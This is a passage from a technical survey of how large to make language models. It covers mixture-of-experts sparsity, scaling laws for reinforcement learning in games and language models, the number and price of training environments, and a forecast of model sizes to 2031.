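| Active parameters | 8.5 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Predicted speed, relative to the fastest of the four | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Measured speed, relative to the fastest of the four | 0.84 | 0.69 |

For most of the run, the smaller model had lower loss at the same number of FLOP. At equal chip time, the larger model moved ahead much earlier because it used the chips more efficiently. The final gap was within the noise of the curves, so this result only modestly supports the method.

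Both designs are sparser than the two fastest, and both lost less speed than the program predicted. If the program generally overestimates how much sparsity slows a model, the real optimum is above the recommended range. The estimates also apply to only one set of chips and software. The recommended 256-chip model reaches only 12.4% utilisation, while Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% for training dense models. Better communication software would make sparser models worthwhile even if the scaling law stayed the same.

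### What came after K2

Developers of other large open models have ended up in a similar range:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 32 |
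| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 33 |

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller version of Moonshot's change in a model from South Korea's national AI programme. The developers raised the number of experts from 192 in their previous model to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion.

With Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot increased both total and active parameters, but active parameters by a larger factor. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 16 active experts out of 896, or one in 56, so K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 for each token but a larger share of its parameters. These two shares imply that about 55 billion of K3's 104 billion active parameters are used for every token, compared with 11 billion in K2. Much of the additional computation therefore went into attention and other shared parts.

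K3 can use so many experts partly because each one takes fewer resources to run. According to Moonshot AI, its experts work on a compressed version of each token, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168. *LatentMoE* (2026) explains that halving this width halves both the parameters to read for each expert and the data to send between chips. A designer can then double both the total number of experts and the number active for each token at about the same cost of use. This reduces the hardware demands that limited sparsity in the Amazon calculations.

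Moonshot also had a more general reason for making the model larger. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says Moonshot worried that open models had stayed near 1 trillion parameters while reinforcement learning methods grew more elaborate, and that keeping the base model the same size would limit the gains from better methods. Moonshot reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That figure includes the effects of a new attention design, new connections between layers, the more efficient experts and better data, so it doesn't measure the value of sparsity alone.

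DeepSeek kept almost exactly K2's ratio of total to active parameters in V4-Pro but changed the attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that compress the record of earlier text before searching it. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor V3.2, despite having more active parameters. Moonshot had reduced the compute K2 needs for long texts by removing attention heads. DeepSeek's compression also does this, and leaves more freedom in choosing the active size. Its two V4 models trained on nearly the same amount of text, 33 trillion tokens for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash, or about 670 and 2,500 tokens per active parameter. A compute-optimal rule would not give such different numbers of tokens per active parameter to two models with similar sparsity, so something else must have mattered, probably the cost of use.

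### Reasoning and memorisation

All of these laws rank models by loss. Abnar and colleagues found that models with equal loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, however sparse they were. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, where the answer has to be found in a passage, sparse models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks, but say that this needs more analysis.

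In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura and colleagues found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active compute reasoned better. Memorisation improved with total parameters. Jelassi and colleagues (2024), whom Abnar and colleagues cite, had similarly found that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total size.

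A plausible explanation is that storing a fact takes parameters but retrieving it takes little computation, so the fact can sit in an expert that few tokens use. A reasoning problem needs several operations in sequence on the same information, and inactive parameters contribute nothing to those operations. This explanation also fits the finding by Roberts and colleagues that the best model size is larger for factual questions than for code.

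Loss can't separate the two skills because it averages over all the tokens in a text. A sparse model may predict names and dates better than a dense one and the next line of a proof worse, yet have the same average loss. In the table for 10²² FLOP, going from a sparsity ratio of 8 to 32 lowers the loss by 0.04 but also removes a third of the active parameters. Choosing by a law fitted to loss would always favor the sparser model, even though the denser one might be better for solving mathematics problems. Finding the point where the better choice changes would require a separate curve for each skill.

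K2 is less exposed to this problem than the compute-optimal designs, because Moonshot added experts without reducing the active parameters. But Moonshot measured the compute saving of up to 1.69 times by comparing models at equal loss, and the gain in reasoning may be smaller.

A model can use more computation by writing out its reasoning, and Abnar and colleagues found that this helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. DeepSeek's two V4 models show a similar effect at full scale. Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tests when it is allowed to think for longer. Because Flash has 13 billion active parameters and Pro has 49 billion, Flash can write almost four times as many tokens with the same amount of computation. Flash is still weaker than Pro on the hardest agentic tasks and on knowledge. DeepSeek attributes the knowledge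 gap to Flash's smaller size.

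## Starpilot, Craftax and language models: size when compute goes to reinforcement learning

Every law so far predicts a model's performance after training on text that existed before the run began. In reinforcement learning (RL), the training data are the model's own attempts, so the data change as the model improves. For example, a model learning a game can train on the later levels only once it plays well enough to reach them.

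Each attempt also takes more compute with a larger model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count 10N FLOP per token: the usual 2N for generating and 6N for learning, plus 2N for a reference copy of the original model, which keeps the new one from drifting too far. A model twice as large therefore gets half as many attempts from the same compute.

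The results don't follow the power laws of pretraining, either. The share of tasks a model solves can't exceed 100%, and it often levels off well below that.

### Two games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues tested whether the best size is still predictable under these conditions. They trained small networks on Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with a series of underground levels. Some layers in these networks use each parameter many times per image, so the 6ND rule doesn't apply. The team therefore measured size as the FLOP spent on each frame during training, which makes training compute equal to size multiplied by the number of frames.

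The team first tuned the batch size and learning rate on small budgets and fitted a law to each. It then drew IsoFLOP curves at five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. RL results vary a lot from run to run, so the team trained every size ten times with different random seeds. The best size grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames, which is fairly close to Chinchilla's even split.

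The team then checked its forecasts at larger budgets:

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast best size at 10¹⁸ FLOP (FLOP per frame) | 485 million | 27.3 million |
| Measured best size | 369 million | 26.5 million |
| Rating of the forecast size | 1,103 | 2,063 |
| Best rating at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Forecast rating at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Rating reached at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |

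At ten times the largest fitted budget, the forecast size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much. At a hundred times the largest fitted budget, the team trained only the recommended size in each game, so these runs test the performance forecast but not whether another size would have done better. Both networks ended about 80 points below the forecast, so progress may have been slowing. The Craftax network still scored 54.0%, while the best earlier published result was 20.6%. However, it trained on 135 billion frames, and the earlier network trained on 4 billion.

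The ratings use the Elo system from chess. To apply it to single-player games, the team ran every trained network on the same 1,024 test levels. For each pair of networks, the one with the higher score on a level won that level. A random player is rated zero. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so a network with ten times the compute of another beats it on about four levels out of five.

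The average game score was much harder to extrapolate. In Craftax, it didn't follow a straight line against the logarithm of compute, even within the tested range. A game's designers decide how many points each achievement is worth, so the same amount of learning can add many points or almost none. An Elo rating avoids this problem because it depends only on which network did better, but it has no meaning outside the group of networks being compared.

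Hilton, Tang and Schulman faced the same difficulty in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the closest earlier study to this one. They replaced the game score with "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of training compute that could have produced the same score. Zheng and colleagues point out that this measure works for finding the best size but can't forecast how well a network will play, because it is itself an amount of compute.

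In Craftax, more compute didn't always favor a larger network. Of two sizes the team compared, the larger did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴ and the larger again at 10¹⁵. The team suspects that a change of strategy caused the reversal. Networks first learn to earn points by fighting enemies. Later they learn to enter the dungeon, which is worth more, and stop fighting because they can get in without it. A network that swaps one skill for another doesn't need extra capacity, so the smaller one gains from having seen more frames. The success rates for the two skills changed at about the budget where the reversal occurred, but the team didn't test the explanation by changing the rules of the game.

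The reversal covers a narrow range of budgets, and the law held at much larger budgets. But a developer whose small experiments all fell within that range would have extrapolated in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues don't expect every RL environment to have a scaling law.

### The ceiling on reward

Language models have a more familiar measure of success, the share of problems they solve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this share, R, as an S-shaped function of RL compute, C:

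R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, A was 0.645 and B was 1.7. With that value of B, 90% of the gain takes 3.6 times C_mid, and 99% takes about 15 times C_mid.

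Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. That run took 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off at a success rate of about 0.65. The S-curve fitted to the first half of the run gave almost exactly this ceiling. A power law fitted to the same points forecast a perfect score, and still forecast 0.74 after the team dropped more of the early points.

The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, much of it to compare training recipes on mathematics problems. In one recipe, calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed learning at first. Other choices, such as how the algorithm normalises rewards, made little difference. The combined recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another in three repeats.

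Model size seems to raise the ceiling as well. Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. However, the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and two sizes aren't enough to fit a law. The team left the relation between RL and model size to future work.

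### Efficiency levels off with size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained them on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 new ones. Their law describes the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, L:

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

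k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

X is either RL compute or the number of training problems, and E(N) sets the starting level for each size. The efficiency k is the rate at which errors fall as X grows. It approaches K for very large models and reaches half of K at a size of N₀. For models without instruction tuning, one fit against compute gave K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, which implies:

| Parameters | Efficiency k | Errors remaining after ten times the compute |
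|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 90% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 85% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 80% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 77% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 73% |

Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters doubles the efficiency, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only about a fifth. Scores after full training show the same pattern. The instruction-tuned models solved 38% of the problems at 7 billion parameters, 59% at 32 billion and 62% at 72 billion.

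The largest model did best when the number of problems was limited. Larger models usually did better when compute was limited too, but at small compute budgets the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps. A developer with a small RL budget may therefore do better with the smaller of these two models.

The comparison favours large models because Tan and colleagues count only the compute for RL. On the same text, pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much compute as pretraining a 7-billion-parameter one. A developer who trains from scratch has to include that compute, unlike a team that starts with a finished open model.

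The power law also allows errors to fall towards zero, which conflicts with ScaleRL's ceiling. The runs probably cover mainly the steep middle of an S-curve, where a power law fits well. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the same data well with an S-shaped curve whose floor depends on model size. The constants also vary by model family. K was 0.089 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models and 0.128 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

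With the total number of training examples fixed, models did about equally well whether they saw each problem once or 25 times, and they overfitted only at 100 times. This is probably because the model writes new attempts at a repeated problem, so it doesn't train on the same text again. But the gains from training on mathematics barely carried over to code, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles, so repeating problems can't replace a wider variety of training environments.

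### Attempts, problems and updates

After choosing a model, a developer still has to divide the RL compute between the number of problems in each batch, the number of attempts at each problem, and the number of times the algorithm updates the model. Multiplying the three gives the total number of attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to look for the best combination for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

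The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. It levelled off at 512 on problems that Qwen2.5-7B had solved 30 to 60% of the time before training. The plateau was lower on problems that the model had almost never solved, because many attempts went to problems that gave the model nothing to learn from. The number of problems per batch mattered less, as long as it stayed moderate.

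Cheng and colleagues attribute the value of extra attempts to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. With more attempts per problem, the model improved more evenly. On the easier problems, extra attempts mainly made it more reliable, and on the hard ones they helped it find rare correct solutions.

In the ScaleRL experiments, changing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 made almost no difference when the total batch stayed the same. This is compatible with the result from Cheng and colleagues, who tested up to 2,048 attempts and found the largest effects over that wider range. However, they measured compute in attempts and didn't study how to divide it between model size and number of attempts. With a fixed number of FLOP, a larger model gets fewer attempts in total, so its best number per problem is probably also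 lower.

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compare model sizes under the same compute budget. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and gave the largest about a fifth as many updates as the smallest so that the compute roughly matched. They don't report a single best size, because the best size depended on the budget, the type of reward and the test.

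For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72% of their compute to update the model when simple rules graded the answers, and about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model graded each step of the reasoning.

Most of that difference comes from how they count compute. Suppose that generating or grading a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and that learning from it takes 85% of the usual 6, because their method updates only a small set of added parameters. If the model learns once from every token it generates, updates take 5.1/7.1 of the compute, or 72%, whichever settings work best. Adding the 7-billion-parameter grader lowers the share to 43%. The figures are therefore of little use for deciding how to divide a compute budget. Wilhelm and Kao also found that a formula that ignored the share predicted the reward in left-out runs better than any formula that used it.

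### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

All of these language-model studies start RL from a finished model. Shen and colleagues also varied pretraining, which would be extremely expensive with large language models, so they used chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. They then taught models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The RL experiments covered 36 pretrained models with 20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters.

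Their law combines the two stages:

R = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / 10²⁰)

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L)

R is the share of moderately hard puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, L is its pretraining loss and C_RL is the compute for RL. f(L) is the success rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises this rate from 14% to 24%. The slope g is the gain in success rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope also grows with pretraining, by about 1.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens and by somewhat less for a tenfold increase in parameters.

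The team predicted L with a three-term formula fitted to the chess data, so it could estimate the result of any plan without training the model. It considered 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and 260 total compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. For each size and budget, it tried about 400 ways of dividing the budget between pretraining and RL, and kept the best.

The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. The number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the compute-optimal amount for the pretraining part of the budget. That amount comes from the fit to chess, in which the best model size grows as C^0.63, rather than from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

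RL therefore changes the best size mainly by taking compute away from pretraining. If 28% of the budget goes to RL, 72% remains for pretraining, and the best model is about a fifth smaller than if the whole budget went to pretraining (0.72^0.63 ≈ 0.81).

This effect is much weaker than that of heavy use after release, which can make the best model several times smaller. In the chess runs, larger models gained slightly more than smaller ones from a tenfold increase in RL compute when they had trained on the same number of tokens, even though each attempt by a larger model uses more compute.

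Once the pretraining loss is close to its floor, each further 1% of pretraining compute lowers it by less and less. But under the law, another 1% of RL compute always brings the same gain for a given model, so the best share of compute for RL rises as the budget grows.

RL also takes more chip time than its FLOP count suggests. The 50-million-parameter model needed about 160 hours on H200 chips for 2,000 updates. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the chips would have run at only about 1% of their peak speed. Under this law, a higher price for RL compute hardly changes the best share of the budget to spend on it, so the developer buys less of it. The share stays nearly the same because the gain depends on the logarithm of the compute, and doubling the price therefore lowers the result by nearly the same amount however the developer divides the money.

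Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning (RL) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

The shares of compute given to RL in chess may be too high for large budgets, because the law assumes no ceiling on what RL can achieve. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to show a ceiling. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained models. If larger models level off too, the best share for RL would grow more slowly than the law predicts. The law was also least accurate for the largest of the four sizes, 680 million parameters. When the team predicted those runs from the others, the error was about three times as large as for the smaller sizes. Many splits of compute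 between pretraining and RL gave almost the same result, but the best share for RL rose with compute even after the team allowed for this.

A test on mathematics supports the link between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters and applied RL to versions saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens. The versions with lower pretraining loss again did better after RL, and those trained on more text improved faster. The test used only one model size, so it can't confirm the best size or the 20 to 28% share.

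The best split also depends on how many attempts each question gets after release. In chess, RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For all but the smallest model, RL barely changed the chance of success within 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same compute. A developer who plans for many attempts, as in Train-to-Test scaling, should therefore put a smaller share of compute into RL than one who needs the first answer to be right.

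## Agent-World and related experiments: the number of training environments

Shen and colleagues trained models on chess and Tan and colleagues on mathematics, so neither study shows how much training on a wider variety of tasks would help. A developer who wants a model to browse websites, manage files and repair code needs many training environments, and the number available may affect how large a model is worth training.

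"More RL data" can mean more attempts, more tasks or more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these by what changes. If a model learns to use a travel website, booking the same trip again is another attempt, and booking a different trip is another task. A new environment has different rules, so the model can take different actions, its actions have different effects, or it receives different observations and feedback. Two programs with different code count as the same environment if a model can't tell them apart by interacting with them.

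Few people count this strictly, so an "environment" in one study may be a task in another.

### From game levels to reasoning problems

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, including Starpilot, in which a program generates new levels. Networks trained on few levels did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew. Larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels. The rules of a game stay the same from level to level, so by the strict definition these levels are tasks.

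Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, varied the number of environments used to train language models. They wrote 400 environments by hand, with tasks such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and integrating a function. Each environment generates endless problems, checks the answers, and makes the problems harder once the model solves 90% of those at the current difficulty. The team set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with the same set-up. All four models did better on the test environments when they had trained on more environments.

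A single environment could have supplied as many fresh problems as the run needed, so the narrowly trained models lacked variety rather than quantity in their training problems. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because three of the models have 1.5 billion parameters, one has 7 billion, and they also differ in their earlier training. Strictly speaking, the environments are closer to families of tasks, because the model always reads a problem and writes an answer.

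### From 0 to 1,978 environments

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built environments that behave more like real software. AI agents collected data from the web on thousands of themes, organised it into databases and wrote tools for reading and changing them. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. The team then trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and compared them on four kinds of test task.

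The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and progress slowed after that. Half of the total rise came from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

Variety alone probably adds less than 20 points. The score at zero environments matches that of the original Qwen3-8B, which had none of this training, so the rise includes any gain that training with tools would have produced regardless of variety. The full recipe also starts with 40,000 example runs from a stronger model. It is also unclear from the description of the experiment whether the runs with more environments had the same number of tasks and the same compute.

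A count also ignores quality. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, compared their 85 environments with two larger collections from other teams, AWM and EnvScaler. These are the average scores on four sets of tool-use tests:

| Training | Environments | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | – | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
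| EnvFactory | 85 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The largest collection of environments gave the smallest gain for the 4-billion-parameter model and made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse. The training methods also differed, so the environments may not explain the whole gap.

Xu and colleagues also trained on subsets of 50 and 75 of their environments. Scores on one of the tests rose with the number of environments at all three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They report diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

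### Three exponents

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, put environments, tasks and attempts on one scale. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, mainly on mathematics problems with a Python tool, and varied one quantity at a time over a 32-fold range. The other two stayed at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts for each pairing of a task with an environment. The team measured loss as minus the logarithm of the success rate on test problems and fitted

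L = K/D^α + L_floor

where D is the quantity that varied. A larger α means that the loss above the floor falls faster. The exponents for mathematics were:

| Parameters | Environments | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.02 |
| 14 billion | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of environments removes 25% of the avoidable loss, doubling the tasks removes 16%, and doubling the attempts removes 7%. According to He and colleagues, the three effects rank in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain they tested.

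The gain from environments didn't come from extra training, since every run in that series made about 2 million attempts and 1,000 updates. The model visited each environment 32,000 times when there were 8 environments, but only 1,000 times when there were 256. As a further check, the team kept the rules fixed and changed only the random content, and the exponent dropped to 0.07.

Their explanation is that a new environment requires the model to handle new actions, states and feedback, while a new task in the same environment reuses rules the model has already learned. Another attempt at a familiar task mostly reduces noise in the estimate of what works.

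In the mathematics runs, though, all 256 environments were versions of one Python tool. Some versions kept variables between calls, and others cut off output at 200 characters. A code-repair experiment compared such variants with truly different environments, holding compute and the total number of environments (64) fixed. A model trained on 64 variants of a single code repository solved 18.0% of problems from repositories it had never seen. A model trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. The same change with apps instead of repositories raised the success rate from 28.1% to 36.5%.

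A fit to these and similar web results gave an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants, about the same as the exponent for tasks. Most of the advantage of environments over tasks therefore comes from new worlds. The uncertainty in the world exponent is larger than its stated margin of 0.04, because the experiments used at most 11 worlds.

Environments and tasks also interact. On a grid that varied both, adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments, and He's team concluded that variety in environments is a prerequisite for variety in tasks. The correction they added to their law is much milder:

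−0.18 / (environments × tasks)^0.21

With the published constants, this removes only about a quarter of the benefit of extra tasks when there are eight environments. It also depends only on the product of the numbers of environments and tasks, so it reduces the benefit of extra environments in exactly the same way when there are few tasks.

### A calibration that doesn't fit

The team chose the fixed values of 256, 10,240 and 8 with an earlier set of runs on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same kind of problem. The order of the exponents is missing from these runs:

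| Quantity | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 64 to 256 | 28.1% | 31.2% |
| Tasks | about 2,600 to 10,240 | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Attempts | 2 to 8 | 25.4% | 30.6% |

Increasing the number of attempts helped most here, though it also used more compute. Doubling the environments again, from 256 to 512, raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. With an exponent of 0.41 and the fitted floor of 0.10, the success rate should have risen to about 41%.

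The calibration runs may have held the other quantities at different values, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison between repositories is better evidence than the exponents that variety helps, because it shows a gain at fixed compute and doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

### Does a larger model gain more?

The choice of model size depends partly on whether extra environments help large models more than small ones. The exponents in He's experiments rise slightly with size, but the intervals for neighbouring sizes overlap, as do those for 4 and 14 billion parameters. The increase may still be real, because it appears in every matched comparison the team published, including those for code repair and web browsing. If it is, ten times as many environments would cut the avoidable loss to 37% of its value for the 14-billion-parameter model and to 42% for the 4-billion-parameter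 one.

Other results are mixed on whether larger models gain more from training. Training on Xu's full set of 85 environments raised the average score by 3.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 6.7 at 4 billion and 4.2 at 8 billion. In *Agent-World*, the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter model on two of the three main test suites and slightly less on the third.

The law from He for choosing a budget leaves out any such effect. It adds a separate penalty for model size, with an exponent of 0.30 fitted to models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Because the penalties are added together, extra environments lower the loss by the same amount at every size, so the number of environments does not affect which size is best for a given training budget.

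The team combined this law with a list of how much compute each input uses, measured in units of one small training run (2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP). An environment uses 0.03 units, a task 0.001, one more attempt per pairing 0.003, and each billion parameters 0.15. They raised the first three figures because synthetic data is worth less than real data. In their recipe, the best number of environments grows as C^0.34, tasks as C^0.27, attempts as C^0.13 and model size as C^0.26.

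These exponents can't solve the stated problem. The costs add up to the budget, so a developer with 32 times the budget should spend 32 times as much, but under the recipe no quantity grows by more than a factor of 3.2. The team's own algebra also gives the opposite order of growth. Each quantity grows as C^(ξ/(1+α)), where ξ is the same for all of them, so the quantity with the smallest α, attempts, should grow fastest.

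Solving the problem numerically with the published constants gives a best size of about 2 billion parameters at the smallest budget and 66 billion at 32 times that budget. The recipe gives 14 billion for the larger budget. Neither figure for the larger budget is a good guide to model size, because He and colleagues used a linear approximation of compute that adds separate terms for parameters and attempts. Each attempt takes more compute with a larger model, so compute actually depends on the product of the two.

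A test at the larger budget supports putting resources into variety. The recommended mix, with 500 environments and 9,800 tasks, reached 51.3% success, while a plan that put nearly the whole budget into attempts reached 42.9%. The test doesn't confirm the recommended model size, because the team trained only a 14-billion-parameter model with the recommended mix. They describe the attempts-heavy plan as also keeping the model small.

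None of these works gives a formula for the best model size at a given number of environments. To fit one, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on several numbers of environments, with equal compute for each run. The runs in He's paper vary both model size and the number of environments, but they all use the same number of updates, so the larger models used more compute.

### Are few environments like scarce text?

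Training a model for a long time in a few environments is like training it repeatedly on a small amount of text. The model may learn the peculiarities of those environments, and further training may then help less and less with anything new. If the two cases are similar enough, the number of environments could limit the useful size of a model, as the amount of unique text does. This is an inference from the pretraining results, and no RL experiment has tested it directly.

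The results on variety support part of this claim. In Zeng's experiment, unlimited new problems from one environment couldn't replace more environments. In the code-repair experiment, new repositories helped far more than new variants of a familiar one.

Other results weaken it:

- **Attempts are new text**, which may be why using each problem 25 times did almost no harm in the runs by Tan and colleagues.
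- **An environment can grow with the model.** Zeng and colleagues found that training stalled when the problems stayed easy, but continued when their difficulty rose with the model's ability.
- In Procgen, larger networks did better on unseen levels. If large models overfitted more to limited variety, the reverse would be expected.
- Synthetic environments can extend the supply. In He's tests, with equal numbers of real and synthetic environments, each synthetic one from the best method was worth about 0.71 of a real one. Success fell clearly below that of real environments alone only when synthetic ones outnumbered them by about nine to one.

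Even a close resemblance wouldn't settle whether to build a smaller or a larger model, because the laws from Muennighoff's and Lovelace's teams lead to opposite choices when text is scarce. The answer depends on how quickly repetition does damage, and nobody has measured that for environments at different model sizes.

### The price of an environment and the compute spent on it

Training environments vary widely in price. He et al. paid about $4 for each environment generated by a language model. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, a copy of a commercial website for use in training costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

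In He's calculation, buying new environments comes first only if each costs about $40 or less. A $20,000 website costs 500 times that limit, but one site can hold many tasks. With 100 tasks, the cost is $200 per task.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) suggests comparing an environment's price with the cost of the compute used to train on it. He counts each task as an environment. He assumes that a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a model makes 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000. It could then be reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on building the task. A budget of $1 billion would buy 10 million tasks at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

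A simple calculation shows when roughly equal spending makes sense. Suppose that money spent on environments, x, and money spent on compute, y, each reduce a separate power-law penalty. At the best split,

x/y = (a × P_x) / (b × P_y)

where P_x and P_y are the remaining penalties and a and b are their exponents. Spending should be about equal only if the two products are. If a developer already has plenty of good environments, P_x is small and most of the money should go to compute.

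In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue for spending more on each task. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it stands to gain from this advice. They contrast a few carefully made tasks with many cheap generated ones, which are less varied and give weaker feedback. They assume 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $480 per task in each training run. If a developer reuses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400, and saving a few hundred dollars by using a poor task would be a false economy.

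In the comments on his essay, Greenblatt agrees with the direction but thinks this overstates what companies will soon spend on an average task, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Many tasks need much shorter attempts, and the prices AI companies charge can be three times what the computation costs them. He also expects spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because companies already know how to buy more chips but can't quickly organise enough skilled people to build good environments.

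Model size also affects this comparison. If a model with ten times as many active parameters makes the same number of attempts of the same length, its compute costs about ten times as much, but the task costs no more to build. A $1,000 task costs ten times as much as $100 of compute for a small model, but about the same as the compute for the larger one.

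## A forecast of model sizes to 2031 that combines the constraints

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about trends in AI hardware and training, combined several of these laws into one forecast in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). He expects the largest models to grow from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. The 2031 figure is 500 times the size of Kimi K3.

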